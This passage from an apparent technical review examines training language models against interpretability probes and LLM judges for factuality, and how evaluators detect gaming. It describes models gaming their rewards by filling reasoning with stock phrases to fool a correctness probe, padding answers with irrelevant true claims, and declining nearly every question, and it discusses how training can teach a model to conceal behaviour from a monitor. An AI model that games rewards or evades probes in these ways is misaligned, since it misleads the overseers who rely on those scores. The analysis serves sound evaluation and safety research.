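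None of these checks compares the score that the model was trained to raise with the quality it was meant to represent. In Gemini's grading, the share of detected fabrications that Gemma dealt with properly in a single response rose by 35 points, from 17% to 52%. If the reward probes' average estimate rose by about as much, there is no sign of gaming. If it rose by 70 points, half of that rise was not real. Prasad and colleagues do not report those averages.

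Their appendix does allow a comparison for the classification probe, which chose the claims for Gemma to revisit but did not supply the reward. Its raw count needs careful handling because it misses many fabrications. With corrections placed in the answers, the probe had a precision of 0.85, meaning that 85% of its flags were correct, and a sensitivity of 0.56. If the answers contain N fabrications, it catches 0.56N of them, and these make up 85% of its flags. The total number of flags is therefore:

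0.56N/0.85 ≈ 0.66N

The probe flags about two thirds as many claims as are fabricated, so comparing Gemini's count for the base model with the probe's count for the trained model would show a fall of about a third even if training had changed nothing.

A fair comparison uses each instrument on both models, with no corrections in the answers:

| Instrument | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
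| Classification probe, flags per answer | 12.1 | 10.8 | −10.4% |
| Gemini, fabrications per answer | 17.5 | 15.8 | −10.0% |

After correction using the base model's error rates, the fabrication rate falls by 3.2 points when measured by the probe and 2.7 when measured by Gemini. That is a difference of only half a point, and the probe's sensitivity fell only from 62% to 61%. There is little sign that Gemma learned to hide fabrications from this probe. But Gemma was not rewarded for hiding them, and the probe was trained on Gemini's labels, so the probe and Gemini may make some of the same mistakes.

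Gemini's accuracy therefore matters. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 randomly chosen examples by hand, repeating the web searches and reviewing the labels for both claims and corrections. They do not report how often they agreed with Gemini, so the audit gives evaluators no error rates to use.

### Never standing by a claim

The appendix does show one distortion, in how Gemma handled true claims that the classification probe wrongly flagged. Gemma stood by 37% of these claims before training and none after. The reward explains this, because maintaining a claim always earned 0, even when it was the right response, while any well-formed correction or retraction earned some reward.

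In the full system, this spoils about 0.9 true claims per answer, while the corrections and retractions resolve about 3.1 fabrications. This exchange may be worthwhile, and the 58% figure already accounts for the spoiled claims. But the damage would not show up in an evaluation that counted only resolved fabrications, or in one based on the model's answers with the probes turned off.

Selecting among responses has the same side effect, even without training. When the team drew more responses from the original Gemma and used the reward probes to choose among them, the share of detected fabrications that it handled properly rose from 17% with one response to 34% with 256. The results showed no sign of the later decline that Gao and colleagues had found with reward models. When Gemma scored the responses itself, the share reached only 22%. But as the number of responses grew, the share of wrongly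 flagged true claims that Gemma left alone fell from 37% to less than 1%. The system first takes a majority vote on whether to maintain, correct or retract a claim, so a model that usually corrects or retracts true claims will almost always do so when enough responses are counted.

The corrections can also make the rest of an answer incoherent. This happened in about 3% of answers, after an incorrect correction or retraction near the start. In an answer about the legal case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, Gemma wrote partway through that it had never heard of the case, then alternated between discussing it and retracting what it had just written.

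### A more accurate probe that failed

An evaluator who can check answers exactly can measure gaming directly. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), another Stanford student project, used the arithmetic game Countdown for this reason. The model receives three or four numbers and must combine them to reach a target, using each number exactly once. A short program can check any answer with certainty.

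They started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model already trained on worked examples, and trained it for 100 more steps with the program's verdict as the reward. They then fitted a linear probe to its activations just after it finishes reasoning and before it answers. The probe predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.982 on 406 new problems.

Accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0% when the model wrote 16 answers to each problem and the probe chose one.

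Yeung and Ramaswamy then trained the model for another 100 steps, using the probe's estimated probability that an answer was correct as the reward. The program still checked the answers, but its results no longer affected training.

| Training step | Probe's average estimate | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.2% | 57.2% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 58.2% |
| 40 | 68.7% | 52.8% |
| 60 | 94.7% | 38.5% |
| 99 | 99.1% | 32.1% |

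The probe's estimate rose by 54 points while true accuracy fell by 25, so the probe overstated the change by 79 points. This meets even the strict definition of proxy gaming.

Yeung and Ramaswamy describe accuracy and the probe's estimate as tracking each other for about 30 steps before diverging. But in the first 20 steps, the probe's estimate rose by 11 points and accuracy by only one. A developer who stopped at step 20 and checked only that accuracy had not fallen would have found nothing wrong.

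They also started from the model as it was before any training on the program's verdicts. This time the failure was immediate, with the probe's estimate rising from 47% to 86% by step 20 while accuracy fell from 30% to 19%. Accuracy ended at 17%.

The problem was that the probe had learned to associate neatly structured reasoning with correct answers, because the two tended to occur together in its training data. Yeung and Ramaswamy checked the reasoning for seven kinds of stock expression, such as "let me", "step by step" and words like "verified". The model trained on the program's verdicts used two of the seven on average, and answers that used more of them were more likely to be correct (a correlation of 0.32). The second model trained on the probe used 4.3 on average and at least three in every answer, and the correlation was almost zero.

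For example, in one problem the target was 25 and the numbers were 62, 58, 89 and 68. The model answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which uses every number once but equals 84.

The models in the two runs learned different ways to get good scores from the same probe. The first learned to ramble and give many answers, while the second learned to commit to one answer early. A check designed to detect one of these behaviours could easily have missed the other.

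Prasad and colleagues kept using the original model's activations, whereas Yeung and Ramaswamy ran the probe on a reference copy that they replaced with the latest version of the model in each round. The model could therefore have raised its reward by changing its activations as well as its wording. The stock expressions show that wording contributed to the increase, but not how much. Scoring the final answers with the original model's activations would separate the two effects.

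They tested whether the direction that the probe reads had started to influence the model's answers. Before training on the probe, pushing the activations along this direction made no clear difference to accuracy. After training, pushing at one of the strengths they tried gave accuracy eight points higher than pushing in a random direction. They tried several strengths on only about a hundred partly completed solutions, so chance could explain the difference.

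Adding the probe did not lower accuracy when the program's score remained part of the reward. In one version, Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the two scores. The program scored a wrong answer at 0.1 at most, so the reward for one could not exceed 0.1, however high the probe's score. Accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% after training on the program's score alone. In another version, the probe was used to select four of every eight answers for the model to learn from, and accuracy was 59.8%. Neither gain was statistically significant when Yeung and Ramaswamy counted one answer per problem. Both methods also need a reliable way to reject wrong answers during training, and for factuality the best available substitute is a judge that makes mistakes too.

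### Why the two experiments may have ended differently

The probe that failed had the higher AUROC, so the quality of the probes does not explain the difference. As with the judges that Liu and colleagues tested, accuracy on a fixed set of answers did not predict the outcome of training.

The frozen copy is a plausible explanation, but the experiments differ in many other ways:

| | Prasad and colleagues | Yeung and Ramaswamy |
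|---|---|---|
| Model size | 12 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters |
| Activations used for the reward | The original model's | The latest model's |
| KL penalty coefficient | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| What the reward scored | Short responses to flagged claims | The reasoning before each answer |
| Other conditions on the reward | Must be readable and specific | None |

The KL penalty was 20 times as strong in the factuality experiment, although Prasad and colleagues updated the reference model every 192 steps. The extra conditions probably helped too, because they stopped some easy ways of raising the probe's score from earning reward. Neither team varied these features one at a time, so their results don't show how much the frozen copy helped.

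A simpler explanation may be that a model is less likely to game its reward when it always has an honest way to get a reasonable one. Prasad and colleagues rewarded the model for admitting when it did not know a fact. In contrast, when a model cannot solve a sum, imitating good reasoning with phrases such as "let me analyze this step by step" may be the easiest way to increase its reward.

The evidence for the success is also weaker than the evidence for the failure. Gemini's grades would almost certainly have shown a collapse as large as the one in Countdown, but they might have missed a gap of a few points, especially if Gemini and the probes make some of the same mistakes. But the Countdown result comes from a very small model on a single task, with one run from each starting point. Yeung and Ramaswamy found a similarly accurate probe in a model three times the size but did not train that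 model against it.

### The dispute over training on interpretability tools

Goodfire's work revived an argument about whether anyone should train models in this way. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls the practice "the most forbidden technique". The concern is that interpretability tools can reveal a model's misbehaviour only while training does not reward the model for evading them. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes an earlier warning from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Penalising whatever a detector finds may produce fewer bad thoughts, but it also favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

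Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), an essay by Thomas McGrath, accepts that the simplest form of this training fails. In that form, the developer adds the probe's score to the training objective and calculates how each activation should change to lower the score. The model can then evade the probe by shifting its activations slightly. Reinforcement learning with a frozen copy doesn't calculate these changes. It scores the model's text, so the model has to write something different to change the score. McGrath adds that the probe could still detect fabrications in the trained model.

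Prasad and colleagues conclude more broadly that changing a model's behaviour was much easier than changing its representations. That may be true, but the Countdown models also changed their behaviour, and the different text they wrote was worse. Showing that a model has not altered its activations to escape a probe rules out only one kind of gaming.

Critics also worry about losing an independent test. Goodfire proposes to supply training rewards with probes that take little compute, and to test the finished model with other interpretability tools that are slower and more thorough. McGrath acknowledges that this is still hypothetical, and that the tools may rest on the same assumptions about how models represent information, which would limit their independence.

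The essay also describes a more ambitious plan, in which developers would break each training update into meaningful parts and keep only the ones they want. In the online discussion *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, one commenter objected that this would work only if people could correctly interpret every part, because otherwise the optimisation pressure would move to the parts nobody understands. The same objection applies to a reward probe, which detects only what its labelled training data covers.

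*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends research on these methods but doesn't recommend that companies use them on their most advanced models. It points out that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for what developers want, and argues that there is no reason in principle to allow this for a model's outputs but forbid it for its internals. Training tends to produce whatever behaviour most easily improves the score, so a probe doesn't have to be impossible to fool, as long as fooling it is harder than behaving well.

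Training against a probe could make a model more honest. Suppose that 50 of 100 answers contain a fabrication, and the probe flags 45 of those while passing every honest answer. Of the 55 answers that pass, 50 are honest, so reinforcement learning will mostly reinforce honesty at first. This lasts only if the model can easily become more honest. If it can't, it could still increase its reward by producing more fabrications like the five the probe missed.

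In the comments on the post, one critic replied that the main issue is keeping a detector out of training. A developer who trains on a model's outputs can still check its written reasoning and then its activations, but one who trains on the activations has no further level to check. If the bad behaviour seems to disappear, the model may have improved or learned to conceal it.

The post's author answered that a model's internals can be tested in many ways, so if a linear probe stops working, a more complex probe or another kind of tool may still work. The author also doubts that interpretability is yet reliable enough to serve as the final test of a model's safety. If it isn't, developers would have less to lose. The critic was more worried about incentives and expected companies to adopt any useful method unless someone had already proved that it causes concealment. The critic thought this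 put the burden of proof on the wrong side.

They also disagree about reinforcement learning, which the author considers less worrying than adjusting the activations directly through the probe. Another commenter suspects it is worse, because direct adjustment may fool only one probe, whereas a habit learned through reinforcement could fool many. Experiments could settle this, and the author says such open questions are the main reason for doing the research.

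Byrnes agrees with the critics about today's language models, but thinks a different design might avoid the problem. He argues that the human brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways, so a reward that depends on our beliefs does not directly distort them. Reading a reward from a frozen copy achieves something similar, since training cannot change the representations that the probe reads. Byrnes later added that if the system happens to find a form of deception that the probe misses, the reward will still teach the system to repeat that deception. This also applies when the probe reads a frozen copy.

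Experiments that use lie detectors in training likewise produce honest models under some conditions and models that evade the detector under others.

Losing a probe as an independent test is less serious for factuality than for hidden intentions, because a person or a judge with web search can check a claim such as a date without looking at the model's activations. A developer who has trained against a factuality probe can therefore still find out whether the model improved, but has to use something other than that probe.

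## Re-grading trained models with other judges and with people

Published results for factuality training usually come from the team that designed the method, which also chose the model, questions and judge. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues released an independent test of five such methods, grading every trained model the same way. None of the methods did substantially better than the untrained model.

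### Five methods under the same grading

The methods give credit for different things:

- FLAME fine-tunes the model on its own answers to factual questions, then applies DPO to pairs of answers ranked by precision.
- FactAlign uses a fact checker to label whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable, and trains on those labels.
- KnowRL uses reinforcement learning, with +2 for a correct short answer, +1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, plus smaller terms for format and for facts in the model's reasoning.
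- FactGRPO is the reinforcement learning method that Chen and colleagues developed at Meta.
- FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer to a question, adds that estimate to the prompt, and uses a reward that depends on it.

Amatya and colleagues applied all five to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o graded the resulting models' answers to 1,000 questions from SimpleQA and 817 from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. VeriScore graded 495 biographies and 253 answers to Alpaca-Fact, a set of everyday requests for information. Every model answered the same questions, so the team could compare each one with the original model question by question. Paired tests like this detect smaller differences because a hard question usually lowers both scores. The team also adjusted for the number of comparisons.

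| Model | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Precision, biographies | Precision, irrelevant claims filtered out | Precision, Alpaca-Fact | Accuracy, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 40.3% |
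| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 17.0% |

Only two improvements were statistically significant. One was in FAITH's filtered precision on biographies, and it came from answers with almost no content. The other was in FactGRPO's filtered F1, which combines precision with the number of supported claims and rose from 0.325 to 0.342. Some losses were much larger, including FactGRPO's fall of more than 18 points on TruthfulQA.

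On SimpleQA, accuracy alone would have hidden a large rise in wrong answers. The untrained model answered 3.4% of the questions correctly, declined 81.2% and got 15.4% wrong. The model trained with FactGRPO answered 5.2% correctly, but it declined only 41.4% and got 53.4% wrong. FAITH's model never declined and got 95.1% wrong.

These results are weaker evidence about the methods at full strength. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, with smaller budgets than the original teams, and for the main alignment stage they trained LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights) instead of the whole model. That stage changed accuracy on short questions by less than one percentage point and precision on long answers by less than three. In most cases it hardly raised the rewards either. FLAME's answers scored lower on FLAME's own reward than the untrained model's did, and KnowRL's answers scored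 about the same as the untrained model's on KnowRL's reward. Proxy gaming requires a gain on the measure a model is trained against, and there was little gain here.

The team also tried to reproduce each method in its original setting, and succeeded in reproducing some of the improvements. They tested the model that FactAlign's developers had released against its starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0 per answer, while supported ones rose from 30.5 to 32.4. The overall gain was about the same when the checker used an archive of Wikipedia instead of web search. FLAME's 70-billion-parameter version beat standard training on biographies by 2.6 points, compared with 5.6 in the original paper. In a test of general helpfulness, its answers won 37.7% of comparisons with the standard model's, down from 51.2% in the original paper. The team had to substitute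 its own reward models and a newer judge, so it could not isolate the cause of these differences.

### How true but irrelevant claims raise FactGRPO's reward

With S supported claims out of T, FactGRPO's reward for a properly formatted answer is:

R = S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μw

The second term rewards detail. The third rewards relevance, with w equal to 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues set λ to 0, which removed the separate reward for detail, and μ to 0.1, which limited the relevance reward to at most 0.1, while the first term can approach 1.

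Adding one supported claim changes the first term by:

(S + 1)/(T + 2) − S/(T + 1) = (T + 1 − S)/[(T + 1)(T + 2)]

Adding a true claim always raises the first term, even if the claim has nothing to do with the question, because S is never larger than T. If an answer makes ten claims and four are supported, the first term is 4/11, or 0.36. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises it to 14/21, or 0.67, and adding three is enough to offset the loss of the whole relevance bonus. The incentive is strongest when the model knows little about the subject, because low precision leaves the most room for improvement.

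Amatya and colleagues found answers that fit this description. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model wrote that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the first term of the reward. A request for a biography of Rangi Te Kanawa produced facts about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa, which scored 0.67 on the same term. These examples come from a training run that left out the relevance term, but a bonus of 0.1 would not have outweighed such scores.

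The team calls this reward hacking. Its data show that the reward can be exploited, but not that training taught the model to exploit it. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained a true but irrelevant claim, compared with 36% to 46% for the other methods that wrote long answers.

Chen and colleagues themselves provide better evidence by training the same model with different parts of the reward. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's.

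| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

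Rewarding precision and detail without relevance produced the highest precision and the lowest win rate. The team read those answers and found that the model had added true but general statements that were less relevant to the question. If the purpose was to give useful factual answers, this meets even the strict definition of gaming. Copying from source documents is a similar shortcut, and in both cases the fact checker can be right about every claim. Adding a relevance term to the reward largely solved the problem here, though precision was one or two points lower than when precision alone was rewarded.

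### Published and reproduced gains

The table compares FactGRPO's published results with those from the first reproduction run. A second run that included the relevance term gave similar results.

| | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| Precision, Alpaca-Fact | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
| Supported claims per biography | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
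| Supported claims per Alpaca-Fact answer | 30.7 → 36.9 | 20.0 → 18.1 |

The reproduction used more prompts, and the untrained model scored ten points higher on biographies than in the published results, so only the changes in score are comparable. The published gains are about 20 points, and the reproduced gains are between one and three.

The obvious explanation is the short training run. Amatya and colleagues trained for 400 steps, about 11% of the original number, and the average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718. Before evaluating the model, they had predicted a gain far below the published one.

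The reduced budget can't fully explain the missing gain, though. Before reinforcement learning, FactGRPO fine-tunes the model on about 3,000 examples of careful reasoning. In the original experiment, this stage alone raised precision by about ten points on both sets of questions. The reproduction used the same released examples, but precision changed by only 0.2 points on each set. So a large part of the published gain was missing before the shortened reinforcement learning stage began. One run is not enough to find the cause.

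The original evaluation also has gaps. Chen and colleagues sensibly used different language models to extract and check claims, with Llama-3.3-70B doing so during training and the original VeriScore models in the final test. But both followed the VeriScore procedure with web search, so neither would penalise a true but irrelevant claim. The team did not have people check any answers, because of the cost, which an earlier study put at about $4 per answer.

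### Good scores from nearly empty answers

FAITH had the highest precision on biographies because its model's average biography fell from 274 words to three. Amatya and colleagues traced the drop to the fine-tuning stage, in which the model learns to reproduce the short reference answers of quiz-style datasets. Reinforcement learning left the length unchanged.

FAITH's result on Alpaca-Fact depends almost entirely on how answers without claims are scored. They count as zero precision, which gives FAITH 10.1%. Leaving them out gives 78.1%, well above the untrained model's 61.8%. The two figures imply that only about 13% of FAITH's answers made a checkable claim.

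KnowRL's released model shows the same effect with refusals. Its developers reported that accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 1.92% to 4.56%, and Amatya and colleagues measured a similar rise, from 2.00% to 5.71%. This measure excludes questions the model declines to answer. In Amatya and colleagues' test of 500 questions, the share the model declined rose from 10% to 93%, and the number it answered correctly fell from nine to two.

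The reward makes this outcome likely. The part that grades the answer gives 2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the chance of being right is p, an attempt earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, which is more than declining earns only when p is above two thirds. In four of the reproduction's five training runs, the model ended up declining at least 97% of the time. In the fifth, which followed the procedure described in the original paper, it declined about 0.2% of the time.

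### How far the choice of grading moved the scores

Amatya and colleagues then varied the grading while keeping the answers fixed. Several of these changes moved the scores more than the training methods had.

To check relevance, a language model marked which claims answered the prompt. For models that wrote long answers, removing the other claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact. It also reversed the small differences between FactGRPO and the untrained model. FactGRPO went from 0.9 points behind to 1.8 ahead on biographies, and from 0.6 ahead to 2.0 behind on Alpaca-Fact.

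Switching the evidence from web search to Wikipedia lowered precision on biographies by about 20 points, because Wikipedia articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. The switch also moved FLAME and FactGRPO from below the untrained model to above it in the ranking, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant.

Replacing GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b as the judge changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA and raised the untrained model's accuracy from 41.6% to 46.6%. The differences between models were more stable. FactGRPO was about 18 points behind under one judge and 17 under the other, but FactAlign's two-point lead almost disappeared.

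F1 depends on how many supported claims an answer needs to count as complete. For biographies, the team used 20, the median number of claims in an earlier set of answers. Adding the answers from one more training run would have raised the median to 23. With that value, FactGRPO's only significant gain was no longer significant.

Repeating the same grading also changed the results. Two runs of VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of the answers. Paired tests do not remove this noise, so a gain of one or two points in a single run is hard to interpret.

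### What the human audit found

The two team members labelled 300 claims by hand, 50 from each of the six models, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They saw the same kind of search results that VeriScore uses and judged whether these supported each claim. Both decided that 24 of the 300 were not claims.

When the two agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the claims that VeriScore had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Most of its mistakes were therefore false alarms. VeriScore accepts about 35% of the claims in the untrained model's biographies. If the audit's percentages held there, the share of supported claims would really be about:

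0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35 = 57%

The measured fabrication rate of 65% would fall to about 43%. This is a rough estimate, because the sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and of relevant and irrelevant ones, from two sets of prompts.

The same calculation implies that VeriScore misses very few unsupported claims but wrongly flags about 40% of supported ones, so measurement shift could be large. If training halved that 40%, the measured fabrication rate would fall by about 11 percentage points without any reduction in fabrication.

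Amatya and colleagues report the audit only for all six models together, so it cannot show whether the error rates changed with training. About 25 rejected claims per model would be too few to tell anyway. The annotators had to ignore their own knowledge and rely on the evidence they were given, so the audit tests only how well VeriScore judges claims against search results.

The relevance labels had a similar weakness. People confirmed 99% of the claims the language model had marked as relevant, but only 55% of those it had marked as irrelevant. The drops of 4 to 15 points are therefore upper limits.

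### Re-grading a single gain

A second judge can also test a single result with little extra work. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct to follow complicated instructions. Gemini 3 Flash supplied the reward by checking each answer against a list of requirements. On 81 test prompts, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.756 to 0.795, a gain of 0.039. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the gain was 0.023 and no longer statistically significant.

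The gain was about 40% smaller with the second judge, but Rao and Callison-Burch also generated new answers for that judge to grade, so the drop may not be due to gaming. The trained model scored 0.795 with both judges, and the gain shrank because the untrained model scored higher with the second, at 0.772. With 81 prompts, a difference of 0.016 between the two gains could easily be chance. The first gain was also probably too high, because they chose the best of ten versions of the model using the same 81 prompts. Having both judges grade both sets of answers would have separated the effect of the judge from random variation in the answers.

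Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) graded the same answers in several ways in *Beyond Reasoning*. They trained three models to answer short factual questions without writing out any reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B compared each answer with the reference and supplied both the reward and the final score. On one dataset, Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4%.

To check for gaming, Yang and colleagues had people grade 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The judge's grades matched theirs on 89% of the earlier answers and 95% of the later ones, and the judge never accepted an answer that people rejected. The researchers argue that gaming would have reduced agreement, so the increase is evidence against it.

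The individual counts are less reassuring:

| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct according to people | 56 | 64 | +8 |
| Correct according to the training judge | 45 | 59 | +14 |
| Correct answers that the judge rejected | 11 | 5 | −6 |

Agreement rose because the judge wrongly rejected fewer correct answers, and this alone added six points to the measured gain. The team suggests that training makes answers more definite and so easier to grade. When five other judges graded the same 200 answers, the gains ranged from 6 to 14 points, and the training judge's gain was tied for the largest.

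With so few answers, the fall in wrongful rejections could be due to chance. Even if it is real, most of the improvement remains. Correcting the Natural Questions results for these error rates gives a rise from about 37.5% to 50.3%, or 13 points instead of 16. This correction is approximate because the error rates come from two models and two datasets combined.

### What companies report about new models

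Developers of leading models also publish judged error rates, usually with much less detail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. It reports how often each model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. Astra did substantially better on both measures.

In the card's section on hallucinations, OpenAI does not say what graded the answers or whether the same grader was used in training, so readers cannot tell whether this was a held-out measure. OpenAI does give such details elsewhere in the card, noting that half the prompts in one set of jailbreak tests came from an attacker model that had not produced training data, and that the team built two of the alignment tests after training had finished.

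The conversations may also favour the newer model, because users of earlier models had flagged them for those models' mistakes. If two models each get 10% of questions wrong, but not the same 10%, the second will look far better on questions that the first got wrong. If the flagged conversations include some of Sol's, this could explain part of Astra's advantage. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use, but does not discuss how the selection affects the comparison.

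The published figures also changed. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the launch announcement first gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. Within hours these became 2% and 9.4%, and by the next day they had returned to the original values. The gap between the models narrowed only slightly, from 8.0 to 7.4 percentage points, but Astra's reduction relative to Sol rose from 66% to 79%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model and the test setup. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy said that the system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside the company can calculate how much of the variation is random.

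Anthropic reports correct and incorrect answers separately when comparing its models Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources. Mythos 5.1 declines to answer less often and gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score is slightly lower. If only correct answers were counted, it would have looked like the better model.

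## Testing whether a probe still works after training

A frozen probe's readings can drift even when the model isn't trained against it, so an evaluator who compares readings from before and after training has to test the probe as well as the model.

### Shifted scores and lost separation

A frozen probe's scores can all rise or fall together, or the probe can stop distinguishing fabricated claims from true ones. Either failure can lower the measured fabrication rate even if the model fabricates just as often.

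Suppose a model makes ten claims, four of them fabricated, both before and after training. The table gives the probe's raw scores, before it converts them into probabilities. The probe flags every claim that scores above 0.

| | Scores of the four fabricated claims | Scores of the six true claims | Claims flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3, 2, 1, −0.5 | 0.5, −1, −1.5, −2, −2.5, −3 | 4 | 0.96 |
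| After, if all scores fall by 1.5 | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −2 | −1, −2.5, −3, −3.5, −4, −4.5 | 2 | 0.96 |
| After, if the probe loses separation | 1.5, −1.2, −2.2, −3.2 | 0.5, −1, −1.5, −2, −2.5, −3 | 2 | 0.50 |

The measured rate halves in both cases, from 40% to 20%. If all the scores fall by 1.5, the claims keep the same ranking, and lowering the threshold to −1.5 makes the probe flag the same four claims as before. The evaluator could also keep the old threshold and remeasure the error rates. Sensitivity is now 2/4 and the false-positive rate is 0, so the Rogan–Gladen correction gives 0.20/0.50, or 40%, the true rate.

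Changing the threshold can't fix a probe that no longer separates true claims from false ones. Lowering the threshold to −1.3 brings the reading back to 40%, but two of the four flagged claims are true. The correction still works in principle, but it now divides by an s − f of only 0.08, so an error of two points in the reading becomes an error of 24 points in the corrected rate, compared with four points after the simple shift.

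Recalibration needs labelled claims from the optimised model. Without labels, an evaluator might lower the threshold until the probe flags as many claims as before, but that assumes the fabrication rate has not changed, which is what the evaluator wants to find out.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports a case in which a probe's scores shifted upward, with almost no other change, after an update to the underlying model. The probe's AUROC rose by just 0.003, too little to reveal a problem. But with the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 1%, false positives became almost six times as common, and sensitivity rose by 19 percentage points.

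### What each test isolates

Three tests help to find out why a probe's accuracy has changed. All of them use labelled claims from the optimised model's answers.

| Test | Model that reads the answers | Probe | What could explain a change from before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe on the base model | Base | Original | The text |
| Frozen probe on the optimised model | Optimised | Original | The text, the representations or both |
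| Refitted probe | Optimised | Trained afresh | How much information a new probe can still read |

In the first test, the base model reads the optimised model's answers and the original probe scores the resulting activations. The base model and the probe are unchanged, so only the text can have altered the result. Prasad and colleagues computed their probe rewards this way. In the second test, the optimised model reads the same answers. Any difference between the two results must come from changes in the optimised model's representations.

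Suppose the probe had an AUROC of 0.87 before training. On the optimised model's text, it now scores 0.85 using the base model's activations and 0.62 using the optimised model's, while a probe refitted to the optimised model's activations scores 0.86. The change in the text has hardly made fabrications harder to detect. The representations have shifted, but a new probe can still recover the information. If the original probe also scored 0.62 using the base model's activations, shifted representations could not explain the drop. The model would now be writing fabrications that the probe cannot detect, which is much more worrying if the probe supplied the reward.

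*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses a further combination, in which the trained model reads text that the *base* model wrote. This isolates changes in the representations. It also saves work, because the evaluator already has labels for the base model's text. But it cannot show whether the probe works on the kinds of claims the trained model now makes.

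If a refitted linear probe fails, the information may still be present in another form. Fel and colleagues at Goodfire show this with an image model that classified birds photographed over land or water. They used LEACE to remove linearly decodable information about the background from one layer. A refitted linear probe at that layer had an AUROC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98, and linear probes could detect the background again within two layers. They therefore recommend trying a nonlinear probe, then another layer, and finally a different model that reads the text.

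A refitted probe also has its own threshold and error rates, so an evaluator can't treat the difference between its readings and the old probe's as an improvement. If its labels come from the judge that supplied the reward, it may reproduce that judge's mistakes.

### Training against toxicity probes

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared training probes, held-out probes and refitted probes in one experiment. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, reply to toxic online comments. They labelled the replies with a text classifier and trained the probes to predict those labels from the model's activations.

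The team tried two kinds of training. For DPO, the model wrote five replies to each comment, and the least and most toxic, as scored by either the classifier or the probes, formed a preference pair. For ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate toxic comments while a penalty pushed down the probe's score. Each method used either one probe or ten. The team kept two more probes out of training and fitted another two from scratch afterwards.

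| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one-probe penalty | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten-probe penalty | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

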